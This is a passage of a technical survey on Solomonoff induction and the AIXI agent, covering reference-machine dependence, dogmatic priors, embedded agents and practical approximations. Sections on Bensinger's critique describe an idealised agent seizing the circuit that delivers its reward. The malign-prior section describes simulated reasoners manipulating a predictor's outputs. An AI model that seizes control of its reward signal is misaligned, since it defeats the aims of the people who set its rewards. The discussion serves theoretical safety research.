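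Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to measure how natural a computer is without choosing a reference machine, on the idea that unnatural computers should be hard to emulate. In his process, a universal computer runs on random input until it happens to start emulating another, which in turn starts emulating a third, and so on. If this process settled into a stable pattern, the share of time spent on each computer would measure how natural it is. Müller proved that no such stationary distribution exists on the set of all computers. He also argued that the reason for the failure suggests that every other attempt to remove the machine-dependent constants must fail. Restricting the process to certain subclasses of computers can remove some of the dependence, but then someone has to choose the subclass.

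Averaging over all machines does not remove the arbitrary choice either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* defines a predictor that mixes the Solomonoff priors of all universal machines, giving each some weight, and proves that the result is always a Solomonoff prior for some single machine. It also proves the converse, that every Solomonoff prior is an average of this kind. This is because subtracting a small multiple of such an average from a given prior and rescaling the remainder leaves another Solomonoff prior. Adding the multiple back then gives the original prior as a weighted average. Depending on the weights, averaging can therefore produce any Solomonoff prior, so the arbitrary choice of a machine becomes an arbitrary choice of weights.

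Sterkenburg accepts that there may be a good independent argument for one machine, but it could not rest on universal reliability, because all Solomonoff predictors share that. Such arguments, he writes, "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases". If he is right, a designer who defends a reference machine is defending an inductive bias, just like a designer who defends any other prior.

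### Accepting a subjective starting point

Some authors welcome the dependence. *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation* (2013) treats the choice of machine as a way to give an agent prior information. An agent with an arbitrary machine may need a very long history to neutralise the machine's influence, while a well-chosen machine reduces the training data the agent needs. Neth's argument is not a problem for subjective Bayesians, who expect a prior to express substantive assumptions. They can use a Solomonoff prior like any other, but then they cannot claim that it is objective.

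Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland try to keep more than this by replacing the search for absolute simplicity with an information vantage point, meaning everything the predictor's maker already has access to. Someone who knows *Hamlet* can specify it by its title, while someone with no copy needs the full text. Formally, the machine U can read background data q, and M^q(x) is the probability that U prints a sequence starting with x when its program is random. Special-purpose languages can be included in q, so a maker who has a better language than U's loses little by starting from U.

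Their main theorem compares M^q with any rival predictor that has code p. Up to a constant, M^q's total log loss on x exceeds the rival's by at most

log2( M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x) )

where M^(p,q) can read p as well as q. This is the number of bits that knowledge of p would save in predicting x. A rival that has next year's sports results in its code can beat M^q by a wide margin. But Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that a short program with access to q and random bits is very unlikely to produce code that contains much new information about x. On their view, nobody at that vantage point can expect to build a much better predictor.

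If the maker knows only the grue language, M^q could still predict a one after ten zeros. The theorem guarantees only that its loss will not greatly exceed that of any rule the maker could easily have written, including "all zeros". Ebtekar and colleagues accept this, and write that "we cannot be sure" that M^q will predict accurately. They also note that, for a finite store of data, U together with q is equivalent to another universal machine. Their proposal therefore makes the maker's existing knowledge a reason to choose one machine over another, but that knowledge differs from one maker to the next. The proposal also does not resolve Neth's dilemma, because M^q is incomputable and two makers with the same q may run approximations that never agree.

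A maker must also decide which observations belong in the background. Suppose the agent has seen n zeros. If they form the start of the sequence to be predicted, the probability of a one tends to 0 as n grows. If the maker instead puts them into q and starts a new sequence, the probability of a one stays above a positive constant that does not depend on n. In the first case, the predictor competes only with rules that also predict the zeros, and few of those switch to ones at exactly the right moment. In the second, it competes with rules for the new sequence alone, and "always 1" is a short one. Ebtekar and colleagues recommend a single long sequence to minimise the total loss over a lifetime, and a fresh start for each episode to limit the loss in each one.

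## Agents that act on the universal prior

In passive prediction, the forecaster has no effect on the sequence being predicted. Legg's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008) gives the examples of predicting the movement of the planets and predicting the stock market without being rich enough to move prices. A chess player's moves, however, partly determine which positions come next. In the late 1990s Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's theory to this active case by combining it with decision theory, which produced an ideal agent named AIXI.

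### How AIXI chooses an action

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes an agent and an environment that take turns. In cycle k the agent outputs an action a_k. The environment answers with a percept e_k, which consists of an observation and a number r_k, the reward. The record of all actions and percepts so far is the interaction history. AIXI picks its next action by the rule

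a_k = argmax_{a_k} Σ_{e_k} max_{a_{k+1}} Σ_{e_{k+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_k + … + r_m) · ξ(e_1…e_m ‖ a_1…a_m)

where

ξ(e_1…e_m ‖ a_1…a_m) = Σ 2^-|p|, over all programs p for which U(p, a_1…a_m) prints e_1…e_m

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The function ξ is the counterpart of M for an agent that acts. Each program p is a possible environment that reads the agent's actions and prints percepts. It must print each percept before it reads the next action. Programs that contradict the history contribute nothing, and shorter programs get more weight. The bracket adds up the rewards from now through cycle m, the horizon, which is the last cycle the agent considers. Each Σ averages over the percepts, which the agent does not control, and each max picks the best action. The two alternate because the agent sees e_k before it chooses a_{k+1}. "Argmax" is the action that achieves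 the maximum.

Suppose an agent can pull a left or a right lever, and only two environment programs are possible. Program E is 3 bits long and gives a reward of 0.5 for each left pull and 0 for each right pull. Program F is 4 bits long and gives 0.5 for left and 1 for right. E is one bit shorter, so it has twice F's weight, and their normalized weights are 2/3 and 1/3.

With one cycle left, the left lever gives a reward of 0.5 and the right lever gives 1/3 on average, so AIXI pulls left. With two cycles left, pulling right first also tests that lever. If the reward is 1, the agent pulls right again for a total of 2, and if it is 0, the agent switches to left for a total of 0.5, which makes the average total 1.0. If the agent had to choose both pulls in advance, a plan starting with the right lever would give at most 0.83 on average.

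| Cycles left | Expected total, left every time | Expected total, right first and then the better lever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 6.33 |

With three or more cycles left, AIXI tests the right lever. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because its formula already includes the value of information. The horizon matters a great deal. Hutter gives the example of an agent that is rewarded only when it wins a game of chess, and which would play very badly if it maximised only the next reward.

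According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), no agent earns a higher expected reward than AIXI on average over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, but AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the best policy for the mixture ξ. It also introduces AIQI, a related agent that still needs a prior but mixes programs that predict its own future total reward instead of programs that model the environment.

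### Why the prediction guarantees do not carry over

When a forecaster watches a sequence, every new symbol tests every program on the list, but a lever pull tests only what the programs predict for that lever. Programs E and F both predict 0.5 for a left pull, so an agent could pull left a million times without changing their shares, and only a right pull can distinguish between them.

For the actions that the agent takes, ξ's predictions converge to the true probabilities. Hutter points out that this does not guarantee that AIXI's behaviour converges to that of an agent who knows the environment, and he gives two examples. In the first, there are two possible environments and two actions, 0 and 1. In one environment, taking action 1 first leads to "heaven", with a reward of 1 in every cycle, and taking action 0 first leads to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever. In the other environment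 the actions are swapped. An agent that does not know which environment it is in will get no reward in one of the two, whatever it does. Unlike a forecaster, who loses only one bet by getting the first symbol wrong, the agent cannot recover from a wrong first action.

In the second example, one of a large number N of actions is correct and the others earn nothing. If N is about a million, a program of roughly 20 bits can specify the correct action. A forecaster predicting a deterministic sequence of that complexity makes only about 20 wrong guesses, since it learns the correct bit after each one. An agent may have to try nearly a million actions, because each failure rules out only the action it tried. Hutter concludes that no useful bound on an agent's errors can depend on K(μ) alone.

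He nevertheless expected AIXI to be "universally optimal", and labelled this a claim. Legg reported in 2008 that universal agents converge to optimal behaviour in any setting where a general agent can do so. Two years later, Laurent Orseau proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* that AIXI can be suboptimal. Leike and Hutter describe the result as showing that AIXI's behaviour never becomes optimal in some computable environments.

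### The dogmatic prior

A third program for the levers can stop the agent from ever learning. Program G, which is 1 bit long, pays 0.5 for each left pull until the first right pull, then 0 for that pull and every pull after it. The shares are now 8/11 for G, 2/11 for E and 1/11 for F. Over ten cycles, the expected total reward is 1.73 if the agent tries the right lever first and 5 if it pulls left every time. A longer horizon does not help, because the expected reward per cycle from trying the right lever first stays below 0.2.

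The agent therefore never pulls the right lever. All three programs predict the 0.5 it keeps receiving, so their shares never change. If F is the true environment, the agent earns half of what it could have, even though every prediction it tests is correct. On a machine where G takes 9 bits, the same agent would try the right lever at once, with an expected total of 6.27.

Leike and Hutter prove that this can happen with the full prior. They take any computable policy π (a rule that assigns an action to each history), any universal mixture ξ and any small number ε. They then define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π and gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure from it. The new prior is

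ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

which is again a universal mixture. While the agent follows π, both parts make the same predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights of 1 to ε. With total rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, leaving π is worth nothing if ν is true and at most 1 if ξ is true. The expected value of leaving is then at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. As long as π itself promises more than ε, AIXI sticks to it. Leike and Hutter call ξ′ a dogmatic prior because the fear of hell keeps the agent loyal to any policy whatsoever.

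In one example, an agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. A policy that gets only every third bit right receives an average reward of 1/3 per bit. AIXI with a prior that is dogmatic about this policy will also average 1/3, while random guessing would average 1/2.

The complaint about the arbitrary language is much more serious for agents than for forecasters. The length of the translator between two machines limits the harm that a bad machine can do to a forecaster, but not to an agent. Leike and Hutter calculate that a program for the ordinary machine needs only about −log2 ε extra bits on the dogmatic one, which is 10 bits for ε = 0.001. The translator in the other direction has to describe the policy π, but this description can be short, as it is for "always pull left". Ten extra bits would add at most ten bits to a forecaster's log loss over a lifetime, but they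 can determine everything that an agent does.

Another prior can make AIXI indifferent between all its options. The universal machine that defines this prior reads m random bits, flips each of the agent's first m actions (0 or 1) whose corresponding bit is 1, and then passes the actions to the environment program. The agent's choices therefore don't affect the probabilities of the first m percepts, so every policy is equally good for an agent that cares only about those m cycles. Leike and Hutter consider this machine unnatural because its shortest program is longer than m bits.

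These results also affect the measure of intelligence that Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, which is a policy's average reward over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI has the highest score by definition if the measure and the agent use the same machine. With different machines, AIXI's score can come arbitrarily close to the minimum, and on some machines an agent that does nothing scores almost the maximum.

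### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The definition contains no weights, so it seems to avoid the choice of a machine, but Leike and Hutter show that every policy satisfies it, including the worst ones.

Suppose a rival seems to beat some policy π in this sense. The two policies must choose different actions after some history. We can write a program that reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. π does better than the rival in this environment, so the rival does not beat π everywhere. The program only needs to store one history and one action, so it exists even if π is incomputable. The class of all computable environments therefore includes one that rewards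 π over the rival, however foolish π is.

### What remains provable

Some guarantees still hold. While AIXI follows its own policy, its estimate of the reward that policy will bring converges to the true value. An agent with a horizon of one cycle, which Leike and Hutter call "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it", also succeeds at predicting sequences, whatever its universal prior.

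A stronger result holds for ergodic Markov decision processes. In these environments the next percept depends only on the current state and action, and no action can permanently cut the agent off from any part of the environment. A Bayesian agent converges to optimal behaviour if all its hypotheses are of this kind and its horizon grows without limit. This agent is restricted, however, because it assumes from the start that no mistake is permanent.

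No agent can converge to the optimal value in every computable environment. BayesExp, a Bayesian agent with added periods of forced exploration, achieves the weaker goal of an average shortfall that tends to zero, whichever universal machine defines its prior. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is a good standard. BayesExp has to take actions that it predicts are very likely to be dangerous, and an agent can also meet the standard by falling into a trap, where its actions make no difference and any behaviour is therefore optimal.

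A commenter on the forum post *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* suggested a learning phase in which a human operator overrides the controls and makes the agent try various actions. One forced pull of the right lever would eliminate program G if G is false, but would ruin the agent if G is true. Some universal priors also favour programs in which the punishment for disobedience begins only after the learning phase ends, so no fixed length of training is enough for every universal prior.

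### An agent outside its world

AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and AIXI is incomputable, so no hypothesis contains an exact copy of AIXI. The formula also treats the agent's choices as coming from outside the environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind and matter. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe the game is simulating him.

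Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, argues that this Cartesianism makes Solomonoff induction a poor foundation for artificial intelligence, even apart from its incomputability. A computable approximation would be a physical object that its surroundings could damage. He gives three symptoms of the problem:

- Immortalism: the agent does not take its own destruction seriously, so it might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happens.
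- Preference solipsism: the agent values only its reward signal, so it would take control of the circuit that delivers the signal if it could.
- Lack of self-improvement: the agent has no hypothesis that identifies its reasoning with a process in its hardware, so it sees no reason to upgrade that hardware.

One of three anonymous AIXI specialists who commented on Bensinger's argument replied that AIXI does not need a special concept of death. It could represent death as an endless series of black images with the lowest possible reward, and its hypotheses include programs that output such a series. AIXI might drop the anvil before it had learned that anvils are dangerous, but any learner can make such a mistake, and a designer could use low rewards to teach it to keep away from them. An environment in which damage to the robot swapped the effects of two actions would still be computable. The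 specialist accepted that AIXI cannot fully understand its own workings, but doubted that any agent can. Seizing the reward circuit is not an error from AIXI's point of view, although it is a problem for whoever chose the rewards.

The reply shows that AIXI can represent its own destruction, but not that it will predict this in time to avoid it. People have never experienced their own deaths, but they avoid falling anvils because they generalise from what happens to others. AIXI could do the same only if programs that link what happens to similar machines to its own future percepts are short enough to have substantial weight in the prior, which again depends on the reference machine.

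The leak in the universal prior, which is the probability lost to programs that stop printing, offers another way to represent death. Leike and Hutter mention that it can be interpreted as the chance that the environment ends or the agent dies, though their proofs don't depend on this. If it represents death, a history that stops earns no further reward, which is the same as a reward of 0. If the agent expects a reward of 0.5 in each of ten more cycles, living is worth 5 and dying is worth 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes living worth −5 but leaves dying at 0, so the agent now prefers to die. Such a shift would not change an agent's preferences in ordinary decision problems. The agent also becomes more confident of survival as it ages, because each new percept eliminates the programs that would have stopped by then.

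One can also read the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. A cautious agent would then assume the lowest possible reward for the missing cycles. Subtracting 1 from every reward also lowers that minimum by 1, so it no longer changes the agent's choices.

### Agents that predict their own actions

The most direct way to make AIXI part of its world is to use one universal distribution to predict the whole history, including AIXI's own actions. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI. It treats its actions as evidence, because programs that predicted those actions gain weight. Wyeth and Hutter test it in one of the simplest possible environments, where each percept repeats the action just taken. For some sequences of actions, the joint distribution never reliably learns this rule. The proof reuses the sequence used to show that M's predictions are not lower semicomputable.

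With Solomonoff's normalisation, joint AIXI avoids this failure and learns every deterministic computable environment. Wyeth and Hutter add that the harmful action sequences come from an imagined adversary. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce such a sequence, so it is unknown whether it fails in practice without normalisation.

Other designs give the hypotheses access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that can consult it. The oracle avoids contradictions by answering at random in borderline cases. This lets an agent belong to its own class of hypotheses. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so the agent has an anytime algorithm, and nobody has demonstrated such an algorithm for AIXI itself. But the agent still assumes unlimited computation, and Wyeth and Hutter find it unclear how it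 would treat improvements to itself.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to several agents that predict one another. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, a condition called a grain of truth, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities. The paper uses reflective oracles to satisfy this condition while still including every computable universe.

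Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and a lone cooperator earns 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so an agent that considers only the effects of its action will defect. An agent that gives probability q to the other player making the same choice expects 3q from cooperating and 5 − 4q from defecting. It therefore cooperates if q is above 5/7, which includes playing against an exact copy of itself, where q is 1.

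Meulemans and colleagues argue that the universal prior supports this kind of reasoning because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. They prove that their agents converge to an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs. Those beliefs can still be wrong about untried actions, so self-prediction does not solve the exploration problem.

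### Could reasoners inside the hypotheses influence the prior?

The universal prior penalises long programs but not slow ones. A short program may therefore simulate a universe for billions of years, and intelligent beings may evolve there. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that such beings could influence the predictions of anyone who uses the prior. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, by Mark Xu, develops the argument and credits it to Christiano.

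An agent might use the universal prior to predict the output of a camera. One program for this data simulates the physics of our universe and then specifies which camera to read and how, which takes many bits. A second program simulates a simple universe and prints whatever a simple rule reads from it. The inhabitants of that universe might realise that people elsewhere base important decisions on the universal prior. They could work out what the camera is likely to record and write this wherever the rule might read it. The second program then predicts the camera well without specifying it, because the inhabitants have already picked it out. If the second program is 50 bits shorter than the first, its weight is about 10^15 times as large. Once it dominates the prediction, the inhabitants can change the output when it suits them.

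Such a program resembles the one that prints ten zeros and then ones. The log-loss bound still applies, so on a computable source these programs can cause only a limited number of errors before they lose their weight. This limit protects a forecaster who makes many small bets, but not an agent that can lose everything through one wrong action.

One objection is that the inhabitants cannot know how their universe produces output. *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* considers a machine with 80 instructions, each of which may write a 0, a 1 or nothing. This gives 3^80 possible output rules, and nothing inside the simulation reveals which is the real one. A random guess would be right with probability 3^-80, a penalty of about 127 bits, and sensible agents would not spend resources on it.

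Christiano answered that the inhabitants only have to do better than the camera. Nearly all output rules print nonsense, and a rule that reads one particular camera is extremely rare. He thought that far more rules read something an advanced civilisation could control, such as the most energetic events in its universe, and that the civilisation could write its message in many such places at once. It would not have to make the attempt a priority, since even a 1 per cent probability of trying adds a penalty of only about 7 bits. He conceded that a camera on Earth has some advantage, because it appears earlier in history and in a less crowded world, but he thought the effect was small. The answer depends on program lengths that neither side can calculate.

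The forum post *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a different objection. The inhabitants live inside a program, so they cannot compute the universal prior or simulate anyone who uses it. They can simulate only people who use a computable substitute. A practical substitute would favour fast programs, and a program that first simulates a whole universe is very slow. The inhabitants can therefore influence only the ideal prior, whose users they cannot simulate.

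Commenters replied that influence does not require an exact simulation. One of ten experts advising a government can guess how it decides whom to trust without simulating the government. Another commenter argued that if people approximated the prior with the computers they actually have, programs that simulate civilisations would contribute nothing, because nobody could run them long enough to produce any output. Such programs would affect only the predictions of someone with far more computing power.

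## Programs built to approximate the ideal, and how they performed

To run something like Solomonoff's predictor, designers have to reduce the sum over programs to one a computer can handle. By Putnam's argument, every such reduction leaves some computable sequences that the predictor never learns, so designers mostly choose which sequences to give up. Some designers limit the programs' running time, some allow only one kind of program, and some use an ordinary file compressor instead of searching for short programs.

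A program built to approximate the ideal may predict well because it covers enough of the sum over programs that defines the ideal, or because its builder's assumptions happened to suit the test. Calling the program an approximation does not show which explanation is right, since, as Sterkenburg points out, any computable predictor approximates the ideal on some reference machine. An experimenter has to change the language or the data in a way that should worsen the predictions under one explanation but not the other.

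### Limits on running time

In 1973 Levin described a search that does not have to wait for programs that never finish. It works in phases. In phase i, it runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps, so a program one bit shorter gets twice as much time. By Kraft's inequality, phase i takes at most 2^i steps in total. The search stops at the first program that passes a check, which for prediction is whether the program's output begins with the observed data.

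Suppose that programs A and B from the ten-zeros example each need ten steps to print the zeros. Program A has 5 bits and first gets enough time in phase 9, after the search has used about 1,000 steps in total. Program B has 9 bits and would not get enough time until phase 13, after about 16,000 steps. The search therefore stops at A and predicts another zero. If a one arrives instead, the search resumes and eventually reaches B.

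Finding a program of |p| bits that runs for t steps generally takes on the order of 2^|p| · t steps. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* applies this formula to problem solving in general. At a billion steps per second, finding a 20-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps takes about a second, while finding a 60-bit program with the same running time takes about 36,000 years.

Levin search solves any problem with checkable answers as fast as the best program p for it, up to a constant factor of 2^|p| that does not grow with the size of the problem. It also keeps part of the prediction guarantee: if a program p prints the true sequence at a steady pace, the search makes only finitely many errors. The other programs it can reach before p are at most slightly longer than p, so there are finitely many of them, and each wrong prediction eliminates one. But because the search predicts with one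 program at a time, it can make on the order of 2^|p| errors, while the full mixture makes only about |p|.

*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* suggests reducing the exponent in the search time by learning from past solutions. If the code for a fast Fourier transform keeps appearing in those solutions, the designer can give it a short name. Replacing 200 bits of code with a 10-bit name would make programs that use it 2^190 times faster to find. The whole gain comes from fitting the language to the problems, which is an inductive bias. Comparing searches in the old and new languages on problems from an unrelated field would show how much of the improvement depends on that fit.

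Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, from 2002, keeps the mixture but charges programs for running time. Daniel Filan, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter analysed a variant in 2016 that divides each program's weight, 2^-|p|, by the number of steps t that the program needs to print x. The mixture's probability for x is then at least 2^-|p|/t, so its total log loss on a sequence that p prints is at most

|p| + log2 t

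For a 100-bit program that needs n² steps to print n symbols, the bound is about 140 bits over a million symbols, compared with about 100 for the ideal. If the program needs 2^n steps, the bound rises to more than a million bits, which a predictor could meet by treating each symbol as a coin flip.

Filan and colleagues proved that their variant predicts well whenever a program can estimate the source's probabilities in polynomial time. The variant is computable, but their method for computing it takes doubly exponential time, and they showed that no polynomial-time method exists. This is unsurprising, because for any polynomial-time predictor, Putnam's construction gives a sequence that the predictor gets wrong and that a program can generate in polynomial time.

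Hutter's AIXItl is an agent that considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per action. Each program must output an estimate of its future reward along with its action. A program could be selected because its estimate is too high, so AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a fixed length for ones showing that a program never overestimates. In each cycle it runs every program that has such a proof and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that no program with such a proof can justify a higher estimate within the same limits. However, each action takes on the order of 2^l · t steps, or about 10^30 · t for l = 100, and AIXItl excludes any good program that lacks a short proof.

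### Context-tree weighting

Context-tree weighting, which Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published in 1995, is fast enough for everyday use because it is limited to one simple kind of source. In such a source, the probability of the next bit may depend only on the most recent bits, up to a maximum number D. A binary tree specifies how many of them matter in each case. For example, a tree might use only the last bit if that bit is 0, and the last two bits otherwise. Each leaf stands for one context and has its own unknown probability that the next bit is 1.

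To build the prior over trees, one starts at the root and flips a fair coin to decide whether to stop or split into two branches, then repeats this at each new branch until depth *D*. Trees with fewer branches therefore get more weight. After *a* zeros and *b* ones have occurred at a leaf, the probability that the next bit there is zero is (*a* + 1/2)/(*a* + *b* + 1), which is close to Laplace's rule.

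There are 458,330 trees of depth at most 5 and more than 210 billion of depth at most 6, but the algorithm never has to list them. For each context s, it stores a probability P_s for the bits that followed that context:

P_s = ½ · P_leaf(a_s, b_s) + ½ · P_0s · P_1s

P_leaf is the probability that the rule for a single leaf assigns to those bits, and the contexts 0s and 1s each extend s one bit further back. At depth D, the value is P_leaf alone. The value at the root is the probability that the whole mixture assigns to the data. A new symbol changes the values for only the D + 1 contexts that precede it, so the computation per symbol grows in proportion to D.

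Even with D = 1, this method easily learns to continue the sequence 1010101010, which Laplace's rule cannot do. The figures here assume that the bit before the start was a 0. The tree with a single leaf pools all the bits, five zeros and five ones, and gives the sequence a probability of 0.00024. The tree with two leaves keeps separate counts for bits that follow a zero (five ones) and bits that follow a one (five zeros), and gives the sequence a probability of 0.061. The second tree ends with 99.6 per cent of the weight, and the mixture gives a probability of 0.915 that the next bit is a one, compared with 1/2 for Laplace's rule.

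Because this is an exact Bayesian mixture, its log-loss guarantee holds for every sequence. Over a million symbols, it loses at most about 24 bits more than a forecaster who knows the best two-leaf tree and both biases. But the guarantee covers only trees up to the chosen depth. Suppose a source flips a coin 30 times, prints the results twice, and then starts over with new flips. A short program can predict the second copy of each block perfectly. Context-tree weighting with D = 24 uses only the previous 24 symbols, and the bit it would need to copy is 30 symbols back, so over a million symbols it loses about 500,000 bits more than the ideal.

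### Monte Carlo AIXI

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Joel Veness and colleagues, 2011) describes an agent built with context-tree weighting. The agent replaces AIXI's universal mixture with context trees that predict percepts from recent actions and percepts. It samples many possible futures from this model instead of calculating the expected reward of every possible plan, and it spends most samples on actions that have done well or that it has rarely tried.

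Veness and colleagues tested the agent on small mazes, tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and several other games, without telling it the rules. It came close to the best possible average reward on the smaller games, and on most of them it learned better policies than two earlier learning agents, U-Tree and Active-LZ. In a version of Pac-Man where it could see only part of the maze, it learned some sensible habits but played imperfectly. The tests showed that a scaled-down version of AIXI could learn several different games with the same algorithm.

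One of the games was rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. The best strategy is to play scissors in the random rounds, so that the opponent sometimes wins with rock, and then to play paper against the repeated rock. The average reward in random rounds is zero, but a third of them are followed by a certain win. A quarter of all rounds are therefore certain wins, and the average reward is 0.25 per round. An agent only has to remember the previous round to find this strategy, and context trees represent this kind of pattern.

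The best explanation for the success on such games is therefore that the model class suited them, especially since the researchers set the context length and planning horizon separately for each game. A simple control would keep the planner but change the game so that the opponent reacts to what happened 100 rounds ago. The program for this opponent is only slightly longer, so the ideal's error bound would hardly change, but an agent with a short context could not learn to exploit the opponent.

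### Compressors in place of K

A compressed file together with its decompressor is a program that prints the original. If C(x) is the length of x after compression, K(x) is therefore at most C(x) plus a constant for the decompressor, which makes C(x) a convenient substitute for K(x). We can also turn a compressor into a predictor by compressing xa for each possible next symbol a and weighting each symbol by 2^-C(xa). Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) note in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* that, conversely, the standard method of arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor whose output is about as long as the predictor's total log loss.

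The digits of π show what ordinary compressors miss. Deflate, the method behind gzip, looks for stretches that have occurred before and gives shorter codes to more common symbols. In the first million decimal digits of π, all ten digits are about equally common, and long repeats are no more frequent than in random digits. The compressor can therefore do no better than about 3.32 bits per digit, which is log2 10 and comes to some 415,000 bytes. A program of a few hundred bytes can print the same digits using John Machin's formula of 1706:

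π = 16 · arctan(1/5) − 4 · arctan(1/239)

A predictor based on the compressor always gives each digit a probability of about 1/10, so it loses about 3.3 million bits over the million digits. The ideal predictor loses at most about the length of the short program that prints the digits, which is a few thousand bits. Shuffling the digits at random would leave the compressed size almost unchanged, but no program much shorter than the shuffled list would print it.

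Researchers also estimate K by running every Turing machine up to a small size on a blank tape and counting how often each string appears as output. A string's estimated complexity is minus the logarithm of its share of the outputs, so frequent strings get low values. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* gives the method's range as strings of 1 to 12 bits, and extends it to hundreds of bits by cutting longer strings into blocks and adding up the blocks' values, plus a small amount for repeated blocks.

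Leyva-Acosta, Acuña Yeomans and Hernández-Quiroz (2026), in *On the Empirical Agreement Between Compression and Program-Execution Approaches to Algorithmic Complexity*, tested whether the two approaches rank strings in the same order. They used three models of computation, with tables for strings of up to 12, 8 and 6 bits. Their control used the same blocks and the same penalty for repeats as the program-execution estimate, but set each block's complexity to its length, so it contained no information from running programs.

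The compressors and the program-running estimates agreed only weakly. For long strings the agreement looked strong at first, but both methods give longer strings higher values, which is enough to produce a high correlation. The agreement vanished among strings of equal length, and the control largely accounted for the rest. With the smaller tables, the control agreed with the compressors better than the real estimates did. A researcher who uses one estimate in place of the other may therefore be measuring something different, though the comparison cannot establish which method is closer to K, because nobody knows the true values and the tables depend on the chosen machines.

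The Hutter Prize, which aims to encourage progress in AI, rewards people for compressing one gigabyte of Wikipedia text as far as possible with limited computing resources. According to *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026), the leading entry is a variant of CMIX, which combines many neural networks to predict the file one bit at a time. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) warns against treating good compression as evidence that a model approximates Solomonoff's prior. A model can achieve low log loss without weighting programs by 2^-|p|, because statistical regularities alone may be enough.

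Encrypting the Wikipedia file with a standard cipher and a fixed key would be a useful control. The encrypted file's Kolmogorov complexity exceeds the original's by at most the length of the cipher program and the key, which is tiny for a file of this size. But its bytes look random, so a compressor that depends on the statistics of English would barely shrink it.

### Networks trained on the output of random programs

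The methods above all either search for programs or use a fixed formula. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues instead trained neural networks to imitate the ideal predictor. A universal machine fed coin tosses outputs sequences with the probabilities given by the Solomonoff prior, so a network with the lowest possible log loss on those sequences has to predict like the Solomonoff predictor.

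To generate data in finite time, one has to cap three quantities. Programs have at most L bits, run for at most s steps and print at most n symbols. The resulting prior is

M_{s,L,n}(x) = Σ 2^-|p|, over programs p of at most L bits that print x within s steps

for strings x of up to n symbols. If all three caps and the number of samples grow without limit, the data converge to the Solomonoff prior. A network trained on them converges to the normalised Solomonoff predictor, provided that it is large enough and that training finds the best settings of its weights. With fixed caps, even a perfect network would only match M_{s,L,n}.

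Grau-Moya and colleagues generated random programs in BrainPhoque, a variant of a minimal programming language. BrainPhoque has seven instructions for moving along a tape, changing the current cell, looping and printing. They ran each program for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and let it print up to 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. Most random programs print nothing of interest, so the researchers changed the probabilities of the instructions, which increased the yield of "interesting" programs by a factor of 137. They proved that, under mild conditions, the new distribution is still the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine. By changing the probabilities to get more interesting programs, they were therefore choosing a reference machine.

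The researchers trained five types of network in three sizes. These included Transformers, the design behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older type that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a memory of what came before. The largest Transformer had only six layers. Each network saw 500,000 batches of 128 sequences. Separate networks learned from two other kinds of data, sequences from random context trees and 15 algorithmic tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The researchers then tested each network on 6,000 new sequences.

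Context-tree weighting is the best possible predictor for the context-tree data, so the exact answer is known. The largest Transformer matched context-tree weighting, and the largest LSTM came close. This shows that on this data the networks learned to predict like a Bayesian mixture over an enormous number of trees, although nobody programmed the formula into them.

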